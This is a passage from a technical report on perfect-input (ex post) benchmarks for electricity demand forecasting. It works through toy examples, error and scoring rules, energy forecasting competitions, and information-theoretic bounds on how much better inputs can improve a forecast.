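# Perfect-Input Benchmarks: Testing How Much a Forecast Depends on the Quality of Its Inputs

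## What a perfect-input forecast is

A perfect-input forecast is a forecast of a past event in which an analyst gives the model the actual values of its inputs instead of the estimates available at the time. Analysts use it to learn how much of a model's error comes from its inputs. For example, to forecast tomorrow evening's electricity demand, a power company needs tomorrow evening's temperature, because people run heaters when it is cold and air conditioners when it is hot. Today the company has only a weather forecast. If its demand forecast is wrong, the error may come from the weather forecast, the company's model, or both. Rerunning the model on past days with the recorded temperatures removes the weather forecast's share of the error and leaves the model's share.

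Temperature drives electric load (demand) more than anything else does. An error of 1 °C in the temperature forecast can throw a load forecast off by hundreds of megawatts, according to *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025). Temperature forecasts made 24 hours ahead are off by about 1.2 °C on average, according to *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025), which deals with electricity demand in Zurich.

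Suppose a company forecasts electricity demand at six in the evening as 3,000 megawatts (MW), plus 100 MW for every degree above 20 °C. On Monday the weather service forecasts 30 °C for Tuesday, so the model gives 4,000 MW. Tuesday turns out at 32 °C and customers use 4,350 MW, 350 MW more than forecast. Given 32 °C, the model would have forecast 4,200 MW, so the temperature error accounts for 200 MW of the miss. The other 150 MW would have remained even with a perfect weather forecast. Perhaps the buildings were still warm from a hot weekend, or it was humid, or demand actually rises by more than 100 MW per degree.

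### Three runs of the same model

In the rest of this report, the target is the quantity the model forecasts. An input is any value the model uses to produce its forecast, including forecasts of other quantities. The forecast origin is the moment when someone makes the forecast, and the horizon is how far ahead of that moment the forecast reaches. In the example, the target is demand, the origin is Monday evening, and the horizon is one day.

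The basic comparison uses three runs over the same past days. The operational run uses only what was available at the forecast origin. The perfect-input run uses the inputs' actual values. The no-input baseline is the best forecast the analyst can make without the input being tested, or with the input's long-run average in its place. In the toy model, if the season's average temperature is 28 °C, the baseline is 3,800 MW every day.

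| Day | Temperature, forecast / measured (°C) | Actual demand (MW) | Operational run | Perfect-input run | No-input baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 30 / 32 | 4,350 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 3,800 |
| Wednesday | 27 / 26 | 3,500 | 3,700 | 3,600 | 3,800 |
| Thursday | 31 / 30 | 4,100 | 4,100 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Friday | 24 / 25 | 3,600 | 3,400 | 3,500 | 3,800 |

On Thursday the operational run was exactly right and the perfect-input run was 100 MW too low. The weather service had forecast a temperature one degree too high, which happened to cancel the model's own shortfall. Because errors can cancel like this, the comparison needs an average over many cases. The input gap is the error of the operational run minus the error of the perfect-input run, and the remaining error is the error of the perfect-input run.

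Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, made the operational and perfect-input runs for a district heating network in Munich, where a central plant pipes heat to 11 buildings. They tested two general-purpose AI forecasting models on 208 days between June and December 2024, with a 24-hour horizon. Chronos-2 missed the hourly heat demand by an average of 68.5 kilowatts with measured temperatures and 76.1 with temperatures from a European weather model. For TabPFN-TS, the figures were 72.2 and 77.8. The input gap was therefore 6 to 8 kilowatts, and the error that remained with measured temperatures was at least nine times as large.

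That agrees with the experience of the load-forecasting researcher Tao Hong. His *13 lucky tips for energy forecasting* (2014) treats the perfect-input error as the modelling error and reports that it is very often far larger than the error from predicted inputs. These results don't establish a general rule, though. The Munich days leave out January to May, which includes much of the heating season, and the weather predictions were retrospective, not the ones a plant operator would have received at the time. Spoek and colleagues also point out that weather errors may matter more at horizons longer than a day.

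The no-input baseline tests whether the input improves the forecast at all. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, ran several models on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, with and without the recorded weather for the days to be forecast. Adding the weather improved none of the models. Neupane does not conclude that weather is useless for these homes, because the weather record is suspect. On 68 percent of the days, the temperature reading is identical to that of at least two other days, as if someone had filled gaps by reusing one year's data. Reused values would not be a perfect input, even though they appear in the weather record.

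A model with only calendar inputs gives the same forecast in the operational run and the perfect-input run, because a company knows next week's weekdays and public holidays in advance. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* includes a similar example, a model of Australian beer production whose only inputs are a time trend and the season.

### Measuring the error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their direction. For the operational run in the table, it is (350 + 200 + 0 + 200) / 4 = 187.5 MW.

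The mean squared error (MSE) squares each miss before averaging, so large misses count much more than small ones. Here it is (350² + 200² + 0² + 200²) / 4 = 50,625. Its unit is the square of the target's unit, so people often report the square root, here 225 MW. Spoek and colleagues divide that root by the average demand so that they can compare a small network with a large one.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual value and averages the results, which here gives (350/4,350 + 200/3,500 + 0/4,100 + 200/3,600) / 4 = 4.8 percent. It is popular in load forecasting because it works for utilities of any size. Rubattu, Maroni and Corani (2023), in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, repeat two common criticisms, that MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low, and that it becomes unstable when the actual value is close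 to zero. This instability makes it unsuitable for a single home whose owners are on holiday.

Skill is the proportion of a baseline's error that a forecast removes. Measured by MSE against the no-input baseline, the operational run has a skill of 1 − 50,625/130,625 = 0.61. A skill of 1 means no error, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. Cabrera (2021), in *Predictive Regression Forecasts*, calls the same formula out-of-sample R² and uses the historical average as the baseline. Rubattu and colleagues instead define skill as the improvement divided by the average of the old and the new error, which would give the perfect-input run in the table a skill of 163 percent.

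| Measure | Operational run | Perfect-input run | No-input baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (MW) | 187.5 | 112.5 | 337.5 |
| MSE (MW²) | 50,625 | 13,125 | 130,625 |
| MAPE | 4.8% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Skill (from MSE) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0 |

The share of the error that comes from the input depends on the measure, so any quoted share should name the measure used. By the MAE, the input gap is 75 of 187.5 MW, or 40 percent of the operational error. By the MSE it is 74 percent, mostly because squaring gives Tuesday's large error more weight. The Munich study shows the same effect on real data. Bad temperatures raised Chronos-2's MAE by 11.0 percent and its root-mean-square error by 10.1 percent, but that rise in root-mean-square error is equivalent to a 21 percent rise in MSE.

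All of these grade a single number. Many forecasters issue probabilities instead, and grading those requires a proper score, a rule whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance that demand will pass 4,000 MW scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. If 70 percent is the true probability, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 percent raises the expected score to 0.25.

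The usual proper score for a forecast of the whole range of possible values is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible value, it takes the forecast probability that the target falls at or below that value, subtracts 0 if the value is below the actual one and 1 otherwise, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares over the range of values. If a forecast gives a 50% probability each to 4,000 MW and 4,200 MW and demand is 4,200 MW, the CRPS is 0.5² × 200 = 50 MW. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can grade single-number and probability forecasts on one scale.

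### Perfect forecasts and naive benchmarks

A perfect-input forecast uses perfectly accurate temperatures but the same imperfect model, so it still has some error, which averages 112.5 MW in the toy example. A perfect forecast equals the target and has zero error by definition, so comparing a model with it shows the model's total error but not where that error came from. The perfect-input error is a much more useful benchmark than zero for a team deciding whether to buy better weather data. The value of perfect information, a related idea in decision analysis, measures how much a decision would gain rather than how much a forecast would improve.

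The naive benchmark, a rule that needs no real model, is at the poor end of the scale. The common one in energy is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day or week. Comparing a model with it shows whether the model is worth running. In Munich in 2024, the seasonal naive forecast had a root-mean-square error of 22.51 percent of average demand, while Chronos-2, given measured temperatures, had 12.48 percent, a skill of 0.69 based on mean squared error. Most of the day-ahead load forecasts that European grid operators publish for their zones beat a daily naive baseline, according to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026).

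The no-input baseline removes one input and keeps the rest of the model, so the improvement over it comes from that input. A naive benchmark removes nearly everything, so an improvement over it could come from the calendar, the temperature, the recent history of the target or a better method of fitting the model. Hong considers seasonal naive models too inaccurate to be meaningful benchmarks in most load forecasting, with household demand as one exception. Neupane's results fit that exception, since the best models for the Erbil homes cut the seasonal naive error by only 20 to 25 percent.

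The naive benchmark should have the largest error, followed by the no-input baseline, the operational run and the perfect-input run. Better information cannot raise the expected error of an ideal forecast, which gives the true probabilities for whatever information it has. With a real model, better information can increase the error, as Thursday in the table shows on a small scale.

### Ex post and ex ante

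Econometricians call the operational run an ex ante forecast (Latin for "before the event") and the perfect-input run an ex post forecast ("after the event"). David Giles (2013) gives an example in which he fits a regression of household consumption on disposable income, using data up to the end of 1983. He then makes an ex post forecast of the eight quarters of 1984 and 1985 from the actual incomes in those quarters. A forecaster at the end of 1983 would have had to forecast income as well, and Giles warns that this step can be a major source of error. As *Forecasting with regression* explains, comparing the two runs shows whether the errors come from poor forecasts of the inputs or from a poor model.

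Economists who wanted to judge forecasters rather than models had to separate perfect-input forecasts from those made in advance. Zarnowitz (1992), in *On Short-Term Predictions of General Economic Conditions*, considered only "true ex ante predictions". *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* compares three sets of published forecasts with an in-between category, "quasi ex ante" forecasts, which the researchers generated themselves using models.

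"Ex post" can refer either to when a forecast was made or to what information went into it, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses. Clements (2005) uses the term for forecasts that an analyst constructs after the event to test a model. These include a prediction of the 1997 general election made years later from what was known at the end of 1996. In this report's vocabulary, that is an operational run, even though it was computed after the election.

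Ex post runs became the norm in load forecasting. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, a dissertation written under Hong, observes that most academic studies develop their models with measured weather, often because old weather forecasts are hard to get. At a medium-sized US utility, Li found that choosing models by their operational error instead of their perfect-input error improved accuracy in later operational use by a modest 2.4 percent on average.

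### The energy forecasting competitions

The Global Energy Forecasting Competitions illustrate the distinction, because the organisers had to decide whether to give contestants the temperatures. *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012* (Hong, Pinson and Fan, 2014) describes a load track in which contestants received four and a half years of hourly demand for 20 zones of a US utility, along with temperatures from 11 weather stations, and had to fill in nine missing weeks of demand. Eight of these weeks were gaps within the record, and the organisers supplied the actual temperatures for them. The ninth week came after the end of the record, and contestants had no temperatures for it. Hong calls the eight weeks "backcasting" and the ninth ex ante forecasting, though elsewhere he classifies the whole contest as ex post.

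For the eight weeks, competitors had perfect inputs and also the demand from after each gap. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), whose team came fifth out of 105, describe how they used that later demand in *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition*. They fitted a second model that ran backwards in time and blended its forecasts with those of the forward model, which they note no real forecaster could do. For the ninth week they had to supply the temperatures themselves and used the average for the same period in earlier years. With no weather forecast available, their operational run was practically the same as the no-input baseline.

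Contestants in 2014 had to forecast the next month's load of an anonymous US utility without that month's temperatures or even a weather forecast, as *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) recounts. The winners, Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec (2016), in *Additive models and robust aggregation for GEFCom2014*, generated a range of temperature scenarios and ran them through a load model to get a range of loads. In 2017 the organisers enforced the rule by setting the deadline before the forecast period began. Qualifying-match forecasts for January 2017 were due on 15 December 2016, according to *Automatic Model Building in GEFCom 2017 Qualifying Match* (2019). The paper describes first building the model that would do best with the exact temperatures, and then feeding it reshuffled temperatures from past years.

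These choices affect what the contests can show about methods. Models that use temperature won in all three years, but Hong points out that they had an advantage in 2012 because they were given perfect temperature information. The later contests are fairer evidence for probability forecasts. For single-number forecasts made before the event, he sees no solid evidence that models with temperature beat models that use only past load.

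In the qualifying match of the 2022 BigDEAL Challenge, teams forecast the load of 2007 with the actual temperatures of that year. In the final, they forecast the load of 2018 with day-ahead temperature forecasts, which the organisers released two months at a time. Rubattu and colleagues came third in the qualifying match and sixth in the final. The drop cannot be attributed to the weather forecasts, because the two matches also differed in the years, the utilities, the scoring and the teams taking part. Measuring an input gap requires running the same model on the same days with both actual and forecast inputs.

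## What the benchmark bounds, and under which conditions

Suppose a small town's evening electricity demand, in megawatts, is 100 + 2X + noise, where X is how many degrees Celsius warmer than normal the evening is. X has a mean of zero and a variance of 9, so a typical evening is about 3 °C away from normal. The noise is everything else that affects demand. It has a mean of zero and a variance of 16, and is independent of X.

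Without any information about the temperature, the best forecast is 100 every day. Its error is 2X plus noise, so its expected squared error is 2² × 9 + 16 = 52. A forecaster who knows X can forecast 100 + 2X. The only error is then the noise, and the expected squared error is 16.

In the operational run, the town has a weather forecast that explains 80 percent of the variance of X. X is the sum of a forecast part W, with variance 7.2, and an unforeseen part U, with variance 1.8. The best demand forecast is 100 + 2W. Its error is 2U + noise, so its expected squared error is 2² × 1.8 + 16 = 23.2.

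| Run | Forecast | Expected squared error (MW²) | Square root (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-input baseline | 100 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Operational run | 100 + 2W | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| Perfect-input run | 100 + 2X | 16 | 4.0 |

Better temperature forecasts can remove at most the input gap, which is 23.2 − 16 = 7.2. A weather service that raised the explained share from 80 to 90 percent would remove half of that gap. If the town needs a typical error below 4 MW, it has to look for another input, because no temperature forecast can achieve that.

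The law of total variance extends this arithmetic to any target with a finite variance. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) states the law for an information set I, which is everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | I]) + E[Var(Y | I)]

E[Y | I] is the average of the target Y given the information I, and it has the smallest expected squared error of any forecast using only I. The first term on the right is the variance of that forecast from day to day, and the second is its expected squared error. In the example, 52 = 28.8 + 23.2 with the weather forecast and 52 = 36 + 16 with the measured temperature. Better information increases the variance of the ideal forecast and reduces its expected squared error by the same amount.

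Now let F be the information behind the operational run and G the information behind the perfect-input run, where G contains all of F. Applying the law within each group of days that share the same operational information gives the input gap:

E[Var(Y | F)] − E[Var(Y | G)] = E[(E[Y | G] − E[Y | F])²]

For ideal forecasts, the input gap in squared error equals the average squared difference between the two forecasts. In the example, the forecasts differ by 2U, whose average square is 7.2.

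An analyst can use this as a check because the right-hand side does not involve the outcomes. For the four days in the table of the previous section, the operational and perfect-input forecasts differ by 200, 100, 100 and 100 MW. The squares of these differences average 17,500, but the measured gap was 37,500. The gap was larger because on three of the four days the temperature error and the model's own error pushed the forecast in the same direction. Four days are too few to tell a pattern from chance, but the same discrepancy over several hundred days would mean that at least one of the runs is far from ideal.

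### The theorem on nested information

A similar result holds for many measures besides squared error, and it depends on the score being consistent. A score is consistent for the mean, for example, if a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets the best expected score by reporting its mean. It is strictly consistent if every other number gets a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median. Proper scores are the equivalent for forecasts that state a whole distribution.

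Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, compared two ideal forecasts, one made from an information set F and the other from a larger set G that contains F. They proved that the forecast from G has an expected score at least as good under any strictly consistent score, and that the same holds for forecasts of whole distributions under any strictly proper score.

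This is because a forecaster who has G can always ignore the extra information and issue the forecast based on F. Given what this forecaster knows on a particular day, the ideal forecast from G has the best expected score of all possible forecasts, including the one based on F. The ideal forecast from G therefore does at least as well in expectation on every kind of day, and so also on average. Blackwell's theorem is the corresponding result for decisions.

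The two expected scores are equal only if the two forecasts are the same, except in cases with zero probability. This requires equal means when forecasting the mean and equal distributions when forecasting the whole distribution. The distributions are equal when the target is independent of the extra input given F.

An input can improve one kind of forecast without improving another. Suppose a factory uses exactly its planned power on 80 percent of days, 10 MW more on 10 percent and 10 MW less on the other 10 percent. The maintenance schedule shows whether an increase or a decrease is possible on a given day, but not whether it will happen. Whichever change is possible has a 20 percent chance of happening. The median is the planned level with or without the schedule, so the median forecast's mean absolute error stays at 2 MW. The schedule moves the mean forecast from the planned level to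 2 MW above or below it, reducing that forecast's mean squared error from 20 to 16 MW². The forecast of the whole distribution also improves, with its expected CRPS falling from 1.8 to 1.6 MW.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, illustrated the theorem with a simulation. They drew 10,000 failure times, in months, each the sum of three independent random durations. Three forecasters each issued the true distribution given what they knew. The one who knew only the overall distribution had a mean CRPS of 1.374, the one who also knew the first duration had 0.949, and the one who knew the first two had 0.495.

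Calibration checks alone cannot detect these differences, so a score is needed to show that the better-informed forecast is better. Holzmann and Eulert's main application is value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 percent. An ideal forecast based on the long-run distribution of losses would be exceeded on the right share of days, and so would an ideal forecast based on the latest market data. Likewise, the town in the example could state, without looking at a thermometer, a level that demand exceeds on 10 percent of evenings.

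### The greatest gain under the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. It is strictly proper, and lower is better. The most that an information set can reduce the expected score, compared with a forecast of the long-run distribution, is exactly the mutual information between the target and the information set. DelSole established this in 2004 in work on climate prediction, and *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) works out the consequences for forecasting.

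Mutual information is how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, the expected logarithmic score of the true distribution.

The proof starts by writing the expected score of an arbitrary forecast as the entropy of the target given the information, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast distribution is from the true one. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast is the true distribution, so the best achievable score with the information is the entropy given that information. Likewise, the best achievable score without the information is the entropy of the target. The difference between the two is, by definition, the mutual information.

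When the target and the inputs are jointly normal, their mutual information in nats is −½ ln(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the target's variance that the inputs explain. In the demand example, the measured temperature explains 36/52 of the variance, so the greatest possible gain in logarithmic score is 0.589 nats. A forecaster who knows the temperature gives the actual demand a probability density about 80 percent higher, on a geometric average, than one who doesn't. With the weather forecast, the greatest possible gain is 0.404 nats. The weather forecast provides 80 percent of the possible gain in squared error but only 68 percent of the possible gain in logarithmic score.

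The input gap in this score is the remaining 0.186 nats (figures are rounded), which is the mutual information between demand and the actual temperature, given the weather forecast. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) proves more generally that the gain from one more piece of information is its mutual information with the target, given what the forecaster already knows. The paper forecasts how a panel of people will label the emotion in the next line of a dialogue, given some or all of the panel's votes on the previous line.

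Compressing the inputs cannot raise the greatest gain. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory that Catt explains for forecasting. Rounding a temperature, averaging it over stations or cutting off old data can only reduce the mutual information or leave it unchanged. Suppose a supplier sells the town a daily statement, always correct, of whether the evening will be warmer or colder than normal. If X is normally distributed, the statement explains 64 percent of its variance, and the expected squared error is 29.1. The fallible forecast in degrees has a lower expected squared error, 23.2. Compression leaves the mutual information unchanged only if it keeps everything that bears on the target, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

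Wen and colleagues measured how adding a third real vote changed the forecast on M3ED, one of their sets of labelled dialogues. The third vote improved the forecast by 0.279 nats when the model received the full count of votes, but worsened it by 0.172 nats when the votes were compressed to a majority label. A likely reason is that the majority of three votes hides whether the panel was unanimous.

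The inequality also applies to statistical corrections. DelSole's *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II* includes the result that no manipulation of a forecast can raise its mutual information with the outcome. Correcting a weather forecast for bias can help a demand model use it well, but the correction adds no information unless it draws on new data.

The greatest gain also depends on the horizon. If each value of a series is 0.3 times the previous value plus noise, Catt calculates a greatest gain of 0.047 nats one step ahead and less than 0.005 nats two steps ahead. With a factor of 0.95, the greatest gain is 1.16 nats one step ahead and 0.22 nats ten steps ahead. Temperature forecasts similarly become less informative as the horizon grows, while the measured temperature is equally informative about demand at every horizon. In the example, the input gap in squared error could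 therefore range from nearly 0 for the next hour to nearly 36 for an evening many weeks away.

The formula is exact only for the logarithmic score. For the CRPS or squared error, the mutual information limits the gain but does not equal it. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from data when there are many inputs. Catt considers the estimate most tractable with at most three past values of a single series and at least 200 observations. With a dozen weather inputs, a perfect-input run is usually more practical.

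### Irreducible uncertainty, missing information and model error

Real models rarely make the ideal forecast. If a model uses the operational information F to make a forecast ŷ, its expected squared error has three parts:

E[(Y − ŷ)²] = E[Var(Y | G)] + E[(E[Y | G] − E[Y | F])²] + E[(E[Y | F] − ŷ)²]

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| E[Var(Y \| G)] | Irreducible uncertainty: what stays unpredictable with perfect inputs | 16 |
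| E[(E[Y \| G] − E[Y \| F])²] | Missing information: what perfect inputs would add | 7.2 |
| E[(E[Y \| F] − ŷ)²] | Model error: how far the model is from the best use of the inputs it has | 0 |

The parts add up exactly because the unpredictable part of the target does not correlate with anything a forecaster can compute from the information. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), which uses a two-part version, warns that the sum breaks down if the forecast uses information outside the declared set, because an extra term appears that can be positive or negative. A perfect-input run uses temperatures that nobody had at the forecast origin, so its model error is its distance from E[Y | G], the best forecast with perfect inputs, not from E[Y | F].

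If the town's model overreacts to temperature by adding more than 2 MW per degree, its model error is the square of the excess times the variance of the temperature input. That variance is 7.2 for the weather forecast and 9 for the measured temperature.

| MW added per degree | Operational run | Perfect-input run | Input gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 23.2 | 16 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 25 | 5.4 |
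| 4 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 5 | 88 | 97 | −9 |

The missing information is 7.2 in every row, but the measured gap shrinks and then turns negative. The weather forecast varies less than the actual temperature, so the model's overreaction to temperature adds less error in the operational run. In general, the measured input gap equals the missing information plus the operational run's model error minus the perfect-input run's. Wen and colleagues prove the same relation for the logarithmic score, and in their simulations small training sets sometimes made extra information look harmful.

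The measured gap can also be larger than the error caused by missing information. Suppose the weather service reports the true departure X plus an independent error with a variance of 2.25. This forecast also explains 80 percent of the variance of X. If the town puts it straight into the formula 100 + 2X, the expected squared error is 2² × 2.25 + 16 = 25, and the gap is 9. But the true departure is on average only 0.8 times the forecast departure, so the town does best to multiply the forecast by 0.8 first, which brings the error back to 23.2. So 1.8 of the 9 comes from how the model uses the forecast, and the town can remove it without buying better forecasts.

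Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a particular set of inputs. Suppose that cloud cover causes 10 of the 16 units of noise variance in the example. The irreducible uncertainty is then 16 for a model that uses only temperature and 6 for a model that also uses cloud cover. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know when all the reducible error is gone, because someone may always measure something new. Their breakdown of prediction error also includes a term for errors in measuring the target, since a model that learns from badly recorded demand will forecast badly even with perfect temperatures.

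### Three conditions for the bound

The input gap bounds what better inputs can achieve if the forecasts are ideal for their information, the perfect inputs include everything the operational ones conveyed, and the score suits the forecast.

The requirement that forecasts be ideal is the condition that usually fails. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) remarks that forecasts in real settings hardly ever are. Even simple biases can then reverse the result. Suppose that the weather service's forecasts are 2 °C too low on average, and that the town's model starts from 104 MW instead of 100. The low temperatures take 4 MW off the forecast and the wrong starting value adds 4 MW, so the operational run still has an expected squared error of 23.2. The perfect-input run removes the temperature bias but keeps the wrong starting value, so its error is 16 + 4² = 32. An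 analyst who took this at face value would conclude that the town should avoid accurate temperatures. Lowering the model's starting value by 4 MW reduces the perfect-input error to 16. Fitting a model to several years of biased weather forecasts will automatically produce a compensating constant like this one.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2009) explains why no general ranking exists for forecasts that are not ideal. It splits the expected value of any strictly proper score into the uncertainty of the target, minus resolution, plus a penalty for unreliability. Resolution is how much the probabilities of the outcomes differ from one forecast to another. A forecast is reliable if, for example, it rains on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Better information raises the resolution, but a loss of reliability can outweigh that. The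 same decomposition applies to squared error. For the model that adds 5 MW per degree, the expected squared error is 52 − 36 + 81 = 97 with perfect inputs and 52 − 28.8 + 64.8 = 88 in the operational run.

For such forecasts, the ranking can also depend on which proper score the analyst uses. Taggart and colleagues included a forecaster who knew the first two durations but believed that the third lasts three times as long as it does. This forecaster had a CRPS of 1.001, worse than the 0.949 of the forecaster who knew only the first duration and used it correctly. The logarithmic score, for which lower is also better, reversed the order, with 1.429 for the misinformed forecaster and 1.858 for the other. Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* shows that rankings are generally sensitive to the choice of score when models are misspecified, when their parameters contain estimation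 error, or when neither forecaster's information contains the other's. One exception, according to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), is a way of averaging shares that add up to 100 percent over three or more categories, for which all consistent scores rank any two forecasts alike.

Ehm and colleagues prove that every score consistent for the mean is a weighted average of elementary scores, one for each possible threshold. An elementary score penalizes a forecast only if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the penalty is the distance from the outcome to the threshold. So if the perfect-input run's average penalty is less than or equal to the operational run's at every threshold, no consistent score for the mean will rank the perfect-input run lower. The runs in the previous section's four-day table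 meet this condition. At a threshold of 4,050 MW, for example, the operational run gets a penalty of 300 for Tuesday and the perfect-input run gets 50 for Thursday.

The perfect inputs must also contain everything that the operational inputs conveyed. Suppose the town's weather bulletin covers cloud as well as temperature and explains 80 percent of the effect of cloud on demand. The operational run then has an expected squared error of 6 + 2 + 7.2 = 15.2, where the 2 comes from errors in the cloud forecast. If the analyst replaces the bulletin with the measured temperature alone, the expected squared error rises to 16. Both forecasts are ideal for their information, but neither information set contains the other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

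*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) gives a rule for such cases. Both forecasts must be auto-calibrated, which means that on the days when the forecast is 110, for example, demand averages 110. Of two such forecasts of the mean, one is better under every consistent score exactly when it is more variable in the sense of the convex order. If the forecasts are normally distributed, it is enough to compare their variances. Here the forecast from the bulletin has a variance of 36.8 and the forecast from the measured temperature has a variance of 36, so the forecast from the bulletin is better.

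A simpler remedy is to keep the bulletin in the perfect-input run and add the measured temperature, refitting the model if necessary. The perfect-input run then has all the information the ordinary run has. The error falls to 6 + 2 = 8, and the input gap is 15.2 − 8 = 7.2, the correct value for temperature.

Finally, the score has to match what the forecaster reports. In the factory example, a forecaster who reports the mean forecasts the planned level without the schedule and 2 MW above or below it with the schedule. This forecaster's absolute error rises from 2 MW to 3.2 MW with the better information, because the median, not the mean, minimises expected absolute error. An improper score can favour the wrong forecaster even when two forecasters have the same information. Taggart and colleagues graded their forecasters with the linear score, the negative of the probability density that the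 forecast gave to the outcome. A forecaster who assumed that the third duration was half its true length got the best linear score, ahead of the one who issued the true distribution.

### Bounds for one model, for any model and for a forecaster who sees the outcome

Analysts use "upper bound" to mean at least three different things. In the demand example, the operational run of the model that adds 3 MW per degree has an expected squared error of 30.4, which is 21.6 lower than the no-input baseline of 52.

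| Reference | Expected squared error | Share of the possible improvement that the operational run achieves |
|---|---|---|
| This model with the measured temperature | 25 | 80% |
| The best possible model with the measured temperature | 16 | 60% |
| A forecaster who sees the demand itself | 0 | 42% |

The right reference in the table depends on what the town is willing to change. If it will keep its model but is considering a better weather service, the reference is 25. If it is also willing to replace the model, the reference is 16. Zero is not a realistic target, because part of the distance to it is noise that no forecaster could have foreseen.

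Wen and colleagues found the same problem when deciding which lines of dialogue should get more annotators. Their policy predicts, from features available before any annotation, how much each extra vote would improve the forecast. Researchers usually compare such policies with an oracle that sees the actual label of every item. With an average of one annotator per line, the policy achieved 35 percent of the oracle's advantage over an even spread of annotators on the IEMOCAP dataset, and 41 percent on M3ED. Wen and colleagues call this oracle clairvoyant because part of its advantage comes from seeing random variation in the labels.

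They therefore added a second reference, which fits the same type of regression on the same features, but to the evaluation data with the outcomes included. The policy achieved 83 percent of this feature-class reference's advantage over an even spread of annotators on IEMOCAP, and 93 percent on M3ED. On a third dataset, EmoWOZ, the reference beat the even spread by only 0.007 nats. The features carried almost no useful information there, and the policy did worse than the even spread.

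The feature-class reference is meant to estimate what any model of a given type could do with the given inputs. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, it is too optimistic because it is fitted to the same outcomes it is graded on. In the town example, suppose an analyst fits a constant and a temperature effect to 20 evenings by least squares and measures the error on those same evenings. The expected squared error is 16 × (1 − 2/20) = 14.4, which is below the 16 that the best possible model would have on new evenings.

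The perfect-input run errs in the opposite direction. When tested on enough new evenings, a model given the measured temperature has an error of at least 16, and exactly 16 only if the model is ideal. Its error is therefore an upper limit on the irreducible uncertainty. A better model can lower that limit, but no number of perfect-input runs can show how far the limit is from the true value.

A fixed model can also forecast more accurately with a temperature other than the measured one. If a supplier knew that demand would be 110 MW, it could send the town whatever temperature makes the model forecast 110 MW. The forecast would then have no error, but the supplied "temperature" would in effect be a demand forecast.

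## Choosing the perfect values without giving away the answer

Before making a perfect-input run, the analyst has to decide which inputs to replace and where to get their actual values. The analyst also has to check that those values don't contain information about the target that no forecaster could have had. For example, a supplier who already knew tomorrow's demand could encode it in the temperature values, and ordinary data can leak the target by accident.

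### Which inputs to replace

Calendar inputs rarely need replacing, because the forecaster almost always has the true values already. One exception was 19 September 2022, when Britain had an extra public holiday for the funeral of Queen Elizabeth II. She had died eleven days earlier, so a demand forecast made in August would have treated that Monday as a working day.

Measurements from before the forecast origin, such as this morning's demand, often arrive late, have gaps, or are later corrected. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a live contest between day-ahead forecasting models for European power markets. The platform where European grid operators publish their data lacked 12 percent of the quarter-hourly values for Belgian wind power in September 2026. Replacing faulty past measurements with corrected ones shows the value of better data collection, while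 replacing tomorrow's forecast temperature with the measured one shows the value of better weather forecasts. An analyst who does both should report the two results separately, as river forecasters do with the current state of the river and future rainfall.

A perfect-input benchmark usually replaces forecasts of other quantities, such as temperature, with their actual values, but not forecasts of the target itself, even when the model uses them as inputs. *Incorporating air temperature into mid-term electricity load forecasting models* (Bashiri Behmiri, Fezzi and Ravazzolo, 2023) forecasts Italy's daily demand from one day to six months ahead, and several of its models use the previous day's demand as an input. In a week-ahead forecast, the previous day is still in the future, so these models use their own forecast of its demand. Replacing that forecast with the actual demand of the sixth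 day would turn the week-ahead forecast into a day-ahead one.

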